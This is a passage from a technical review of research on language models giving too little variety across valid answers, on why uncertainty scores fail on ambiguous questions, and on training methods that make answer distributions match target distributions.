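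Parikh had comparable surveys for 20 categories, and in 18 of them people gave more varied answers than the models did. He found no general trend towards more varied answers in newer models. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have become more likely to give the same answers as other models, while the latest generation of Claude has become less likely to.

### What sampling can't show about knowledge

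Repeated sampling may miss an answer that a model can give. GPT-4o never named Lake Ontario in 100 samples at a high temperature, but it did when SimpleStrat's prompts steered it towards different lakes. Tang and colleagues found gaps in GPT-5.5's samples, which suggests that this is common.

Varied answers aren't evidence of knowledge, since the smallest Gemma models produce them by guessing. A correct answer that appears once in 100 samples could also be a lucky guess, particularly when the question has only a few plausible answers.

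The coding results leave the same uncertainty, because Richter and Papadakis compared only the programs. A model that writes ten identical programs may have identified the other readings and chosen the most likely one, or it may not have identified them at all. Asking the same models to list the possible readings of each task would help distinguish these two cases.

It's also unclear how far the gap between describing and sampling extends to questions like those in AmbigQA. Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from their conclusions, and most of the questions in *Verbalized Sampling* have well-known answers. A model that can list all fifty states may have no information about who voiced the snake in one of the films, and changing the prompt would not then produce the missing name.

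## Can uncertainty scores detect a mismatch without the target?

Calculating a divergence requires a target distribution, and nobody has one for most of the questions people ask chatbots. To flag unreliable answers in everyday use, developers need a warning sign that comes from the model alone. Researchers have proposed many uncertainty scores for this purpose, which should be high when a model's answers are likely to be wrong. But *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* points out that most studies check only whether a score predicts which answers are correct. A score could pass that test and still fail to flag a model that always gives the same one of several valid answers.

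The best-known score is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. High values are a warning sign because a model that keeps changing its answer may be guessing. Ensemble methods put the same question to several models and measure how much their answer distributions differ. Researchers also train probes, small programs that predict a model's errors from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the question).

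### One correct answer

Tomov and colleagues measure a model's error with forward KL. They first explain why semantic entropy works on ordinary quiz questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one correct answer, insulin, so the error is −ln p(insulin).

In this case, high entropy guarantees a high error. Entropy can be high only if no single answer has most of the probability, and this limits the correct answer too. With K possible answers and an entropy of H, the largest probability α that any answer can have is the solution of

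−α ln α − (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = H

and the error is at least −ln α. If a model chooses among three hormones with an entropy of 0.95, for example, α is 0.60. Even if insulin is the model's favourite answer, the error is at least 0.51.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a low error, because a model can be confidently wrong. It does make a low error likely if the model performs well on average. Suppose the entropy is at most 0.20, so the top answer has a probability of at least about 0.95. If that answer is correct, the error is at most 0.05. If it's wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.05, and the error is at least 3.0. A model with an average error of 0.3 can make errors that large on no more than 10% of all questions. If its entropy is low on 80% of questions, at most 12.5% of those can be confident mistakes. In general:

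share of low-entropy questions with a low error ≥ 1 − L / (−s ln(1 − γ))

Here L is the model's average error, s is the share of questions with low entropy, and γ is the smallest probability that the top answer can have at that entropy. This guarantee is useless for a model that is rarely confident. If the entropy were low on only 10% of questions, the model could be confidently wrong on all of them.

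### Several correct answers

Neither link holds when more than one answer is correct. A model that matches the Frozen target exactly (0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna) has an entropy of 0.63 and an error of 0. Model A from the earlier examples, which names Elsa 98% of the time, has an entropy of 0.10 but an error of 0.67. A developer who treated high entropy as a warning sign would trust Model A over the model that matches the target.

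Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula that uses only p can solve this problem. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The error is 0 if the target is the same, but ln 3 (about 1.10) if only one of the answers is correct. Any score calculated from p is the same in both cases.

The proof works for any p. The error is 0 if the target is p itself. If the target instead gives all its probability to the model's least likely answer, the error is at least ln K, because the least likely of K answers has a probability of at most 1/K. The error can be even larger when p is uneven. Model A's error would be 0 if the target were also 0.98 and 0.02, but 3.91 if Anna were the only correct answer.

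This result shows that every score of this kind is misleading in some cases, but not how common those cases are, so a score could still be useful on average. The proof also doesn't apply if the developer has other information about the question. For example, Tomov and colleagues point out that if the target is known to be an equal split, the developer can calculate the error exactly from p. High entropy is then a good sign. With three equally good answers, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11 and an error of 1.98, while an even split gives an entropy of 1.10 and an error of 0. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing how ambiguous the question is.

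Ensembles have the same problem. The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information:

MI = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is each model's distribution and p̄ is the average of those distributions. MI can't exceed the entropy of p̄, so with one correct answer, high disagreement also implies a high error. But suppose three models answer the fire-triangle question, and one always says heat, one fuel and one oxygen. Their disagreement is 1.10, the highest possible for three models, yet their average is an equal split. If the target is an equal split too, the average has no error. The disagreement does correctly suggest that something is wrong with the individual models, since each leaves out two answers.

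The opposite case seems more worrying in practice. If all three models always answer "heat", their disagreement is 0 and nothing reveals the missing answers. Models from different companies often give the same answer, as with "oak" in Parikh's one-word census.

### Seven scores on six models

Tomov and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They took questions with one answer from TriviaQA, and questions with more than one from MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, whose targets come from Wikipedia counts.

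They report concordance, which is the probability that, of two questions with different uncertainty scores, the one with the higher score has the larger error. A value of 1 means the score always ranks questions correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
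| One minus the probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Entropy variant that gives relevant words more weight | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among the three base models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Iterative prompting adds a possible answer to the prompt and measures how much the model's reply changes, on the assumption that it changes less when the model has learned the relevant facts. Although the method was designed for questions with several answers, it did little better than the other scores.

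Across all six models, no score exceeded 0.65 on MAQA\* or 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues describe this as close to random, which seems right for MAQA\* but too strong for AmbigQA\*. When semantic entropy was used only to separate Gemma's errors above 0.41 from smaller ones, it scored 0.78 on AmbigQA\* and 0.54 on MAQA\* (0.5 is again chance). This is probably because one answer dominates many AmbigQA\* targets. AmbigQA\* targets have an average entropy of 0.64, compared with 1.11 for MAQA\*.

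Scores also got worse as the target's entropy rose. Many scores ranked the most ambiguous questions in the wrong order more often than in the right one. The theory predicts this, because a model with low entropy on such a question must be giving some of the answers too little probability.

Larger models made semantic entropy more useful on TriviaQA but less useful on MAQA\*, as the base versions of Gemma 3 show.

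| Gemma 3 model | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Entropy is good at detecting the guesses that small models often make. A larger model guesses less, so presumably a larger share of its error comes from neglecting valid answers, which entropy doesn't detect. If this trend continues, semantic entropy will be even less useful on ambiguous questions for today's much larger models.

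Instruction training can make semantic entropy less reliable even when only one answer is correct. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.91 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B but 0.76 for the instruct version. Qwen showed a similar drop, though Llama didn't. A model that gives the same answer every time has an entropy of zero whether that answer is right or wrong.

Part of the gap between TriviaQA and the other datasets may come from errors in the targets. Random errors in p\* would lower the concordance of even a perfect score, and TriviaQA's targets don't depend on Wikipedia counts. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in those counts, semantic entropy's concordance for Gemma fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA\* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA\*. They see this as support for their conclusion, but it also shows that uncertain targets can lower concordance by themselves. Random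 errors can't explain why concordance was below 0.5 on the most ambiguous questions, though, because they would only pull it towards 0.5.

The evidence against probes is the weakest. The proof doesn't cover them, because a model's activations contain information that its answer distribution doesn't. The linear probe also scored best or tied for best on MAQA\* with all six models, though it never exceeded 0.65. It was trained on only about 312 questions at a time, which is few for a probe that takes thousands of numbers per question as input, so more data might improve it.

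### The original MAQA study

In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) were more optimistic about the dataset that MAQA\* builds on. Each of its 2,042 questions has a single reading and several correct answers. The questions cover world knowledge (642), mathematics (400) and common sense (1,000). One is about who judged the first season of "Britain's Got Talent".

Yang and colleagues measured how well each score separates correct from incorrect responses, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One score was consistency, the similarity among five responses to the same question. On world knowledge, consistency averaged 0.81 on this measure over five models for questions with one answer, and 0.79 for questions with several. For entropy, the average over six models fell from 0.75 to 0.68. They conclude that both scores remain useful, especially consistency.

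Much of the disagreement with Tomov's group comes from a difference in the tasks. Yang and colleagues asked for all the answers at once. A request for all three judges has only one complete answer, a list of all three names, so a model that gives a different list each time probably doesn't know the judges. Tomov and colleagues asked for one answer at a time, so a model that names different judges in different replies could be right every time.

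The entropy scores also differ. Yang and colleagues measured how widely the model spreads its probability over the first token of each answer in its list, while semantic entropy compares the meanings of whole replies.

The studies also define error differently. Yang's main measure of correctness is precision, which doesn't penalise a model for leaving out valid answers. The table applies both definitions to three invented models that each give one name per reply when asked for a princess from Frozen. Half of the third model's replies name Elsa or Anna, in the right proportions, and the other half are split equally between two wrong answers, Olaf and Sven.

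| Model | Entropy | Correct replies | KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the target | 0.63 | 100% | 0 |
| Says Elsa 98% of the time | 0.10 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Wrong half the time | 1.36 | 50% | 0.69 |

Entropy correctly identifies the third model as the one that gives wrong answers. But it is a poor guide to KL, because the second and third models have almost the same KL and very different entropies. A developer could reasonably use entropy to catch false statements, but not missing answers.

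These differences probably explain most of the disagreement, but nobody has scored the same replies both ways to check. Both studies found entropy less reliable when a question has several correct answers, even though Yang and colleagues used a more forgiving definition.

Entropy held up better on AmbigQA. For Llama 3 8B, its performance fell from 0.79 on questions with one answer to 0.76 on ambiguous ones, compared with a fall from 0.81 to 0.70 on MAQA's world-knowledge questions. Yang and colleagues explain that models tend to pick one reading of an ambiguous question and answer only that, so entropy works partly because the model ignores the ambiguity.

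### Deciding when to answer

Earlier research studied selective answering, in which a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise says that it doesn't know. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with PaLM, a Google model from 2022. For ambiguous questions, the prompt encouraged the model to state how it interpreted the question before answering.

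One study compared two uncertainty scores for PaLM: the probability the model gave to its answer, and repetition, which is the share of ten samples that matched its most likely answer. On unambiguous questions, the two scores separated right from wrong answers about equally well (0.84 for probability and 0.83 for repetition). On AmbigQA, repetition did better, at 0.82 against 0.73. If at least 80% of the answers it gave had to be right, PaLM could answer 26% of the AmbigQA questions using repetition and 17% using probability. For an instruction-trained version of PaLM, these figures were 53% and 27%.

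The comparison is slightly biased against probability because, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge, the model's statement of the question's meaning lengthens the text and makes its probability harder to interpret. They also counted an answer as correct if it fitted any reading of the question. A model that always named Scarlett Johansson as the voice of the Jungle Book snake would be scored as both confident and correct, even if most users meant the 1967 film. High repetition therefore suggests that an answer is valid under some reading, but not that it's the one the user wanted or the only valid one.

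Cole and colleagues also tried to use uncertainty scores to tell whether a question was ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

### Answering each reading separately

A more promising way to detect ambiguity is to change the question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced ICE, the method that Tang and colleagues later compared with CircleClar. It pools a model's answers to several clarified versions of a question and splits their entropy into two parts:

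H(Y|X) = I(Y; C|X) + average of H(Y|X, C)

X is the question, C the clarification and Y the answer. The first part measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another, and Hou and colleagues use it to estimate ambiguity. The second part is the average entropy that remains after clarification.

Suppose a model's answers to the snake question are split evenly between Holloway and Johansson, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If the model always answers Holloway when the question specifies 1967 and Johansson when it specifies 2016, all of that entropy comes from ambiguity. If its answers are still split evenly for each film, none of the entropy comes from ambiguity, and the model is presumably guessing. The answers to the original question look the same in both cases. ICE can tell the cases apart because it also uses the answers to the questions that specify a year, so Tomov's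 proof doesn't rule it out.

In a test on 200 AmbigQA questions, GPT-3.5 gave the answers and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. ICE scored 0.72 at separating ambiguous from unambiguous questions, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. ICE scored 0.90 when AmbigQA's own rewrites replaced GPT-4's clarifications. This suggests that finding the readings is the hardest step. But the rewrites may also have revealed which questions were labeled ambiguous, because AmbigQA has several rewrites only for questions that annotators found ambiguous.

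A later test found a much smaller advantage. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, used GPT-4 throughout and got 0.61 for ICE and 0.57 for semantic entropy. The smaller advantage could be due to differences in models and prompts, or to chance, because a score from 200 questions is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction.

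Their own method, ShaQ, estimates how much each phrase contributes to the ambiguity. If a man in a suit walks into a bank, for example, he could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a building or a riverside. ShaQ clarifies these phrases separately and together, then credits each with its average effect on the entropy. On AmbigQA, ShaQ scored 0.66 with GPT-4. With GPT-5.4 mini giving and grouping the answers, it scored 0.64 and ICE scored 0.65, so neither is clearly better there. ShaQ did much better than ICE on AmbiEnt (0.78 against 0.55 with GPT-5.4 mini), a benchmark of sentence pairs whose relationship can depend on how an ambiguous sentence is read. ShaQ can also show a user which words to clarify.

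Clarifications can also expose omissions without an answer key, because a model may give an answer to a clarified question that it never gives to the original. Like CircleClar, though, this approach misses readings the model doesn't generate, and it doesn't show how often each answer should appear. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) objects that methods of this kind need too many model calls for live medical question answering.

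### Estimating ambiguity first

If entropy means different things for clear and ambiguous questions, an estimate of ambiguity should make entropy easier to interpret. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) tested this in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous, and two small networks to predict whether an answer is wrong, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. The final prediction averages the two networks' outputs, weighted by the estimated ambiguity.

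The table shows some results for Qwen3-14B. A score of 0 means that using the predictions to choose which answers to withhold is no better than choosing at random. A score of 1 means that the system would withhold every wrong answer before any right one.

| Dataset and uncertainty score | No ambiguity information | Estimated ambiguity | Dataset's ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
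| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| TriviaQA, iterative prompting | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.788 |

Ambiguity information helps, but probably less than the middle column suggests. The classifier's estimates often worked better than the labels it was meant to predict. With iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the actual labels didn't help at all, while the estimates nearly tripled the score. Staliūnaitė and colleagues think this is because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label, but a likelier reason is that the estimates also reflect other information about whether the model is right. The gains were small once the system had all six uncertainty scores.

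The TriviaQA labels are also doubtful, because they came from a language model. Qwen3-14B was right on 75.9% of the questions labelled clear, 67.5% of those labelled ambiguous and 71.9% overall. These figures imply that nearly half of the questions were labelled ambiguous, three times the share Huang and colleagues found with the same approach.

As in the selective-answering study, any valid answer counted as correct. On a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, both "yes" and "no" were correct whenever a question was ambiguous, so the ambiguity label alone was enough to predict that the model was right. The system's near-perfect scores on this set, about 0.97 with the labels, are therefore not evidence that it can detect a mismatch with a target.

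### Learning from known targets

Mukherjee and colleagues train one part of a model to estimate ambiguity by predicting the entropy of the target distribution, and a separate part to estimate error by predicting the model's mistakes. The two parts share no trainable parameters, and neither calculates its estimate from p alone, so Tomov's proof doesn't apply to them.

The correlation between the two estimates fell to about zero during training, while it stayed above 0.7 for older methods. A low correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since two lists of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Mukherjee and colleagues recognise this and also compared the ambiguity estimate with the entropy of the MAQA\* targets. The estimate followed that entropy throughout training.

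The error estimate is harder to defend as a measure of mismatch. It learns from the gap between the model's probability and a label of 0 or 1, not from the KL divergence. If 60% of annotators would say yes to an item and the model gives yes a probability of 0.6, the KL divergence is 0. The gap from a label of 1 is still 0.4, so the training treats some of the ambiguity as error.

Any method of this kind also needs many questions with known targets, and the choice of target affects what it learns. A probe trained on AmbigQA\*, for example, learns to predict how far a model is from the balance of mentions in Wikipedia. A developer who cared about equal weights, or about what users meant, would have to collect different targets and retrain the probe.

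## Training models to give several answers

Prompts and sampling methods work around collapse without changing the model. Training can address it directly, but reinforcement learning, the usual way of training models to reason, tends to make it worse. The model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the program accepts only one correct answer, the model scores best by always giving the most likely one.

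Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who could have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose 60% of such patients have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone. A model earns 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for the wrong one. If it answers appendicitis with probability q, its expected reward is:

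0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

A model that matches the true proportions earns 0.52 on average, and one that always answers appendicitis earns 0.60.

Collapse can happen even if the program accepts every valid answer. Every split between Elsa and Anna then earns the same reward, so the reward does not discourage dropping the rarer name. In the simplest form of this training, an answer's boost is proportional to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model says Elsa 60% of the time, Anna 30% and Olaf 10%, so the average reward is 0.9. Elsa's boost is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and Anna's is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Both names become more likely and Olaf less likely, but the gap between Elsa and Anna also grows.

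### Rewarding a list

Puri and colleagues' method, Multi-Answer RL, trains the model to give K different answers in one response and rewards it for each correct one. A response with duplicate answers gets no reward. For the patient above, a model that lists both diagnoses always gets a reward of 1, so training no longer favors dropping the kidney stone. Most of the experiments fix K at three, so the model can't increase its reward by writing a longer list, but it also has to give three answers when a question has only one valid answer.

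In another version, the model states a confidence qᵢ for each answer, and the reward becomes:

R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty, a standard measure of how far stated probabilities are from what happened. It is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the answer's real chance of being correct. If an answer is right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a confidence of 1.

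Whether these confidences form a probability distribution depends on the question. If only one answer can be correct, a response loses a separate reward for following the required format when its confidences add up to more than 1. Confidences of 0.6 for appendicitis and 0.4 for a kidney stone are then a distribution over diagnoses. If several answers can be correct, each confidence is a separate yes-or-no probability. A perfect response to the fire-triangle question would give heat, fuel and oxygen a confidence of 1 each. Those numbers show that all three answers are valid, but not how often the model should give each one, so they can't replace p in a KL divergence.

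### More correct answers, but a weaker first answer

The main test used DDXPlus, a dataset of patient descriptions, each with a set of plausible diagnoses. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 of these descriptions. The table shows the results for three answers per patient.

| Training | How the model gave three answers | Average correct | First-answer accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
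| None | One list | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1,131 |
| Reward for one answer | Three separate samples | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Reward for one answer | One list | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Reward for three answers | One list | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Reward for three answers, with Brier penalty | One list | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

For the separate samples, "first-answer accuracy" is the accuracy of one sample picked at random.

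The increase from 0.62 to 0.79 overstates the effect of the new reward, because asking the single-answer model for a list raises its score to 0.67. First-answer accuracy also drops in that case, so the request for a list may be the cause.

The scale of the "average correct" column is unclear. Puri and colleagues call the measure coverage and define it as the share of the three listed answers that are correct. But the values exceed 1 on another dataset, which is impossible for a share. And if 0.79 were a share, the second and third answers would have to be right about 97% of the time, although the first is right only 42% of the time. The figures look more like an average number of correct answers. They don't measure recall under either interpretation, because the number of valid answers can exceed three. One printed case has nine correct diagnoses, so three correct answers would be only a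 third of the set.

A gain on this measure is the least surprising result, because the reward counts correct answers and training usually improves whatever it rewards. Changes in other measures, such as first-answer accuracy, are more informative. First-answer accuracy fell on DDXPlus, stayed at 0.19 on a set of trivia questions, and rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on the programming tasks in MBPP.

The three datasets don't include AmbigQA, and none directly tests whether a model can find several readings of a question. The trivia questions come from HotPotQA and have one correct answer each. Puri and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find that answer, so the model was listing guesses about a single fact. The average number of correct answers rose from 0.17 to 0.27.

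MBPP tasks have one reading but many possible programs, and the study counts two programs as different if their code has a different structure. In one printed example, two of the three "different" programs convert two numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one stores the text in variables first. Richter and Papadakis's definition compares the outputs of programs, so under it these two would be the same answer.

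On DDXPlus, the Brier penalty reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy for the first answer from 0.16 to 0.01. On the trivia questions, however, the gap was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The three-answer model tended to make its confidences add up to 1, even though the correct answer was missing from more than 70% of its lists.

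The same pattern appears in a printed DDXPlus case. The model gave pulmonary embolism a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20, which sum to 1, as if only one could be right. The answer set contains pneumonia and tuberculosis, but not pulmonary embolism.

### Pairing each reading with its answer

Two other methods deal with ambiguous questions more directly. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train a model to list up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. For "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", one reading applies the budget to both genres and another applies it only to thrillers. The user can then see which answer fits what they meant, which they couldn't do with a bare list of answers.

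The training data contains only the valid answers, not the readings of the question. The reward is recall if a question has several valid answers, and precision if it has only one.

Rewarding recall alone would encourage a model to list too many answers. An extra answer can raise recall but never lower it, so the model should include any answer that might be valid. The precision reward is supposed to prevent this, since a model that gives two answers to a question with one valid answer gets at most 0.5.

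This works only if the model can tell questions with one valid answer from questions with two. Otherwise, what it learns depends on the mix of training questions. For example, a model might always know the valid answers but not whether the question has one or two. If three quarters of the questions have two, always listing two candidates earns 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.88 on average, and always giving one earns 0.63. If only 11% have two, listing two earns about 0.56 and giving one earns 0.94.

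In Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, 11% of the training questions are ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata repeated those questions until they made up three quarters of the training data. This raised the share of ambiguous test questions for which the trained model found every valid answer from 16% to 61%, but lowered its precision from 81% to 54%.

The next table gives their main results for ambiguous questions, all with the small model Qwen3-4B. Ambrosia and AmbiQT both consist of database requests. The models in the AmbiQT rows were trained only on Ambrosia, if at all.

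| Test | Method | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Every answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA | Prompt only | 62 | 43 | 46 |
| Abg-CoQA | Training on example answers | 48 | 70 | 20 |
| Abg-CoQA | Reinforcement learning | 78 | 54 | 61 |
| Ambrosia | Prompt only | 23 | 31 | 4 |
| Ambrosia | Training on example answers | 69 | 76 | 59 |
| Ambrosia | Reinforcement learning | 82 | 78 | 74 |
| AmbiQT | Prompt only | 21 | 27 | 9 |
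| AmbiQT | Training on example answers | 33 | 51 | 9 |
| AmbiQT | Reinforcement learning | 67 | 58 | 49 |

The AmbiQT results are the most convincing because the model had never trained on those databases. Training on example answers worked well on Ambrosia, but on AmbiQT it produced complete sets of valid answers no more often than prompting alone.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with ambiguity. On Ambrosia's unambiguous requests, reinforcement learning raised recall from 22% to 89%, so the model also learned to write queries in the form the dataset requires. GPT-5.4 had no such training, so it is hard to compare the two models' scores on the ambiguous requests, where GPT-5.4 found every answer 16% of the time and the small model 74%.

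Over-listing remained a problem on Abg-CoQA. For questions with one valid answer, the trained model's precision was 41%, the same as before training. It found the valid answer 91% of the time, so it must have given roughly two answers per question. Saparina and Lapata argue that giving extra answers is better than silently choosing a wrong reading. That is reasonable when mistakes are dangerous, but it would be tiresome in ordinary conversation.

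They also asked people to judge 172 pairs of readings and answers. About nine in ten readings supported the answer that followed, although the reward did not depend on the readings. This result shows more clearly than the recall scores whether the model links its answers to different meanings.

Without documents to consult, Qwen3-4B scored only 13.6 F1 on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions with this method, compared with 6.3 with the prompt alone. A 4-billion-parameter model lacks many of the relevant facts, and rewarding it for listing answers can't teach it those facts.

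### Finding the missing answers automatically

Both of these methods need training questions with several recorded answers, which are expensive to collect by hand. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A2Search*, collected them automatically for 49,938 questions from three existing datasets:

1. Five models that can search Wikipedia each tried every question 16 times.
2. A program removed answers that matched the recorded one. It also dropped all of a model's answers to a question if none of them matched, since that model probably couldn't handle the question.
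3. Four other language models checked whether the search results supported each remaining answer. An answer stayed if at least three of them agreed that they did.
4. Another model merged answers with the same meaning.

This produced extra answers for 19% of the questions. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and accepted 96. But some of the printed examples would fail Lee and colleagues' stricter test. For example, the two answers to a question about where an Ottoman sultan died are Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople.

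A2Search's reward is based on F1, so it penalises both missing and wrong answers. If at least one answer is correct, the reward is:

R = 1 − α(1 − F1)

A response in the right format with no correct answer earns a reward of 0.1. The constant α controls the penalty for an imperfect list, and its value matters a lot.

Suppose a question has one recorded answer. A model could give its best guess, which is right 70% of the time, or list ten candidates that are sure to include the right one. The single guess earns 0.73 on average. The list has an F1 of only 0.18, but it earns 0.84 with α = 0.2, so the model does better by over-listing. With α = 0.4, the list earns 0.67, which is less than the single guess.

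The experiments followed the same pattern. With α = 0.2, the number of answers grew quickly during training, and with α = 0.8 the model settled on almost exactly one answer per question. A reward that includes F1 can therefore still encourage long lists if a single correct answer earns most of the reward. The researchers chose 0.4 for α.

The comparison below uses three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, all of which could search Wikipedia.

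| Training data | AmbigQA F1 | AmbigQA recall | Average F1 on four multi-step benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 49,938 questions, recorded answers only | 44.6 | 38.4 | 44.4 |
| AmbigQA | 47.5 | 43.9 | 31.1 |
| The 49,938 questions with the extra answers | 48.1 | 43.2 | 48.4 |

Training with the extra answers improved recall on AmbigQA by about five points over training on the same questions without them. The result was about as good as training on AmbigQA itself, even though the method needs no annotators. However, 15,000 of the training questions came from Natural Questions, the dataset that AmbigQA also draws on, so AmbigQA wasn't entirely unfamiliar to the model.

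The model still gave too few answers on AmbigQA, averaging 1.45 per question, while the dataset records an average of 2.1. It gave one answer to 77% of the questions, although only about half have a single answer.

### Training toward a known distribution

Rewarding a model for listing several answers doesn't determine how often it gives each one when someone asks for only one. To control that, developers need a target distribution over the answers. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the random-number tests described earlier, trained models directly on such targets by minimising cross-entropy, which also minimises forward KL divergence.

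When Llama-2 was asked for a number from 1 to 10, this training raised the entropy of its answers from 1.07 to 2.29, almost the maximum of 2.30. For baby names, the target was a sample of 200 names from American birth records. The number of different names in 1,000 replies rose from 129 to 490, and most of the replies were names outside the sample.

The effect of training also spread to unfamiliar requests. The researchers trained models on five kinds of request, such as fruits, countries and dates, and tested them on a sixth. Entropy rose in every case. They then asked a model trained on all six kinds for 1,000 fictional biographies. Before training, 764 of the people were born in 1985 and 966 were women. Afterwards, 211 were born in 1985 and 762 were women. The biographies were more varied but still far from balanced, presumably because no training target had covered birth years or gender.

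These models are now old, and the study is mainly of historical interest. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests the same approach on survey answers and computer programs. It measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The collision gap is C(p) − C(p\*), the model's collision probability minus the target's. A positive gap means the model repeats itself too much, and a negative gap means its answers are too varied. For the Frozen question, the target of 0.67 and 0.33 has a collision probability of 0.56. Model A says Elsa 98% of the time, so its collision probability is 0.96 and its gap is 0.40.

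The study proves that forward KL limits the size of this gap:

|C(p) − C(p\*)| ≤ √KL(p\*||p)

The proof compares pairs of answers. The gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the model's and the target's distributions over pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Since the two answers in a pair are independent, the KL for pairs is twice the KL for a single answer, so the limit is the square root of the single-answer KL. For model A, forward KL is 0.67, so the limit is 0.82, about twice the actual gap. The limit is useless when KL exceeds 1, because the gap can't be larger than 1.

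A small KL therefore guarantees a small gap, but the reverse isn't true. Like entropy, the collision gap doesn't depend on which answers the model gives, so a model that outputs Olaf 67% of the time and Sven 33% has a gap of 0.

### Surveys and programs

In the survey experiment, researchers trained four small instruct models on individual answers to three large opinion surveys, using prompts that described the respondent's demographic group. They divided each model's collision probability by that of real respondents, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

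A little training could make things worse. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it came back down. The study explains how this can happen by splitting the average gap over repeated training runs into three terms:

average gap = variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ p\*ᵢbᵢ

Here bᵢ is the difference between the average trained model and the target for answer i, and the variance measures how much the runs differ. The variance and the squared errors can only make answers more repetitive. The last term can be positive or negative, so a model trained on too little data can be too repetitive or too varied.

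The ratio needs a second measure beside it because a model's answers can be about as varied as people's without being the same answers. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio was already about right, but the median total variation distance from the human answers was at least 0.32 for every model and survey. After training on all the data, the median distance was between 0.06 and 0.11.

The drop in total variation is reassuring but not independent evidence, because forward KL also limits total variation. A check on respondents whose answers the researchers had not used to train the models or monitor training gives stronger evidence. The median distance for these respondents also fell for every model and survey, to between 0.19 and 0.28. Some of the remaining distance is sampling noise, since many of these comparisons use only a handful of answers.

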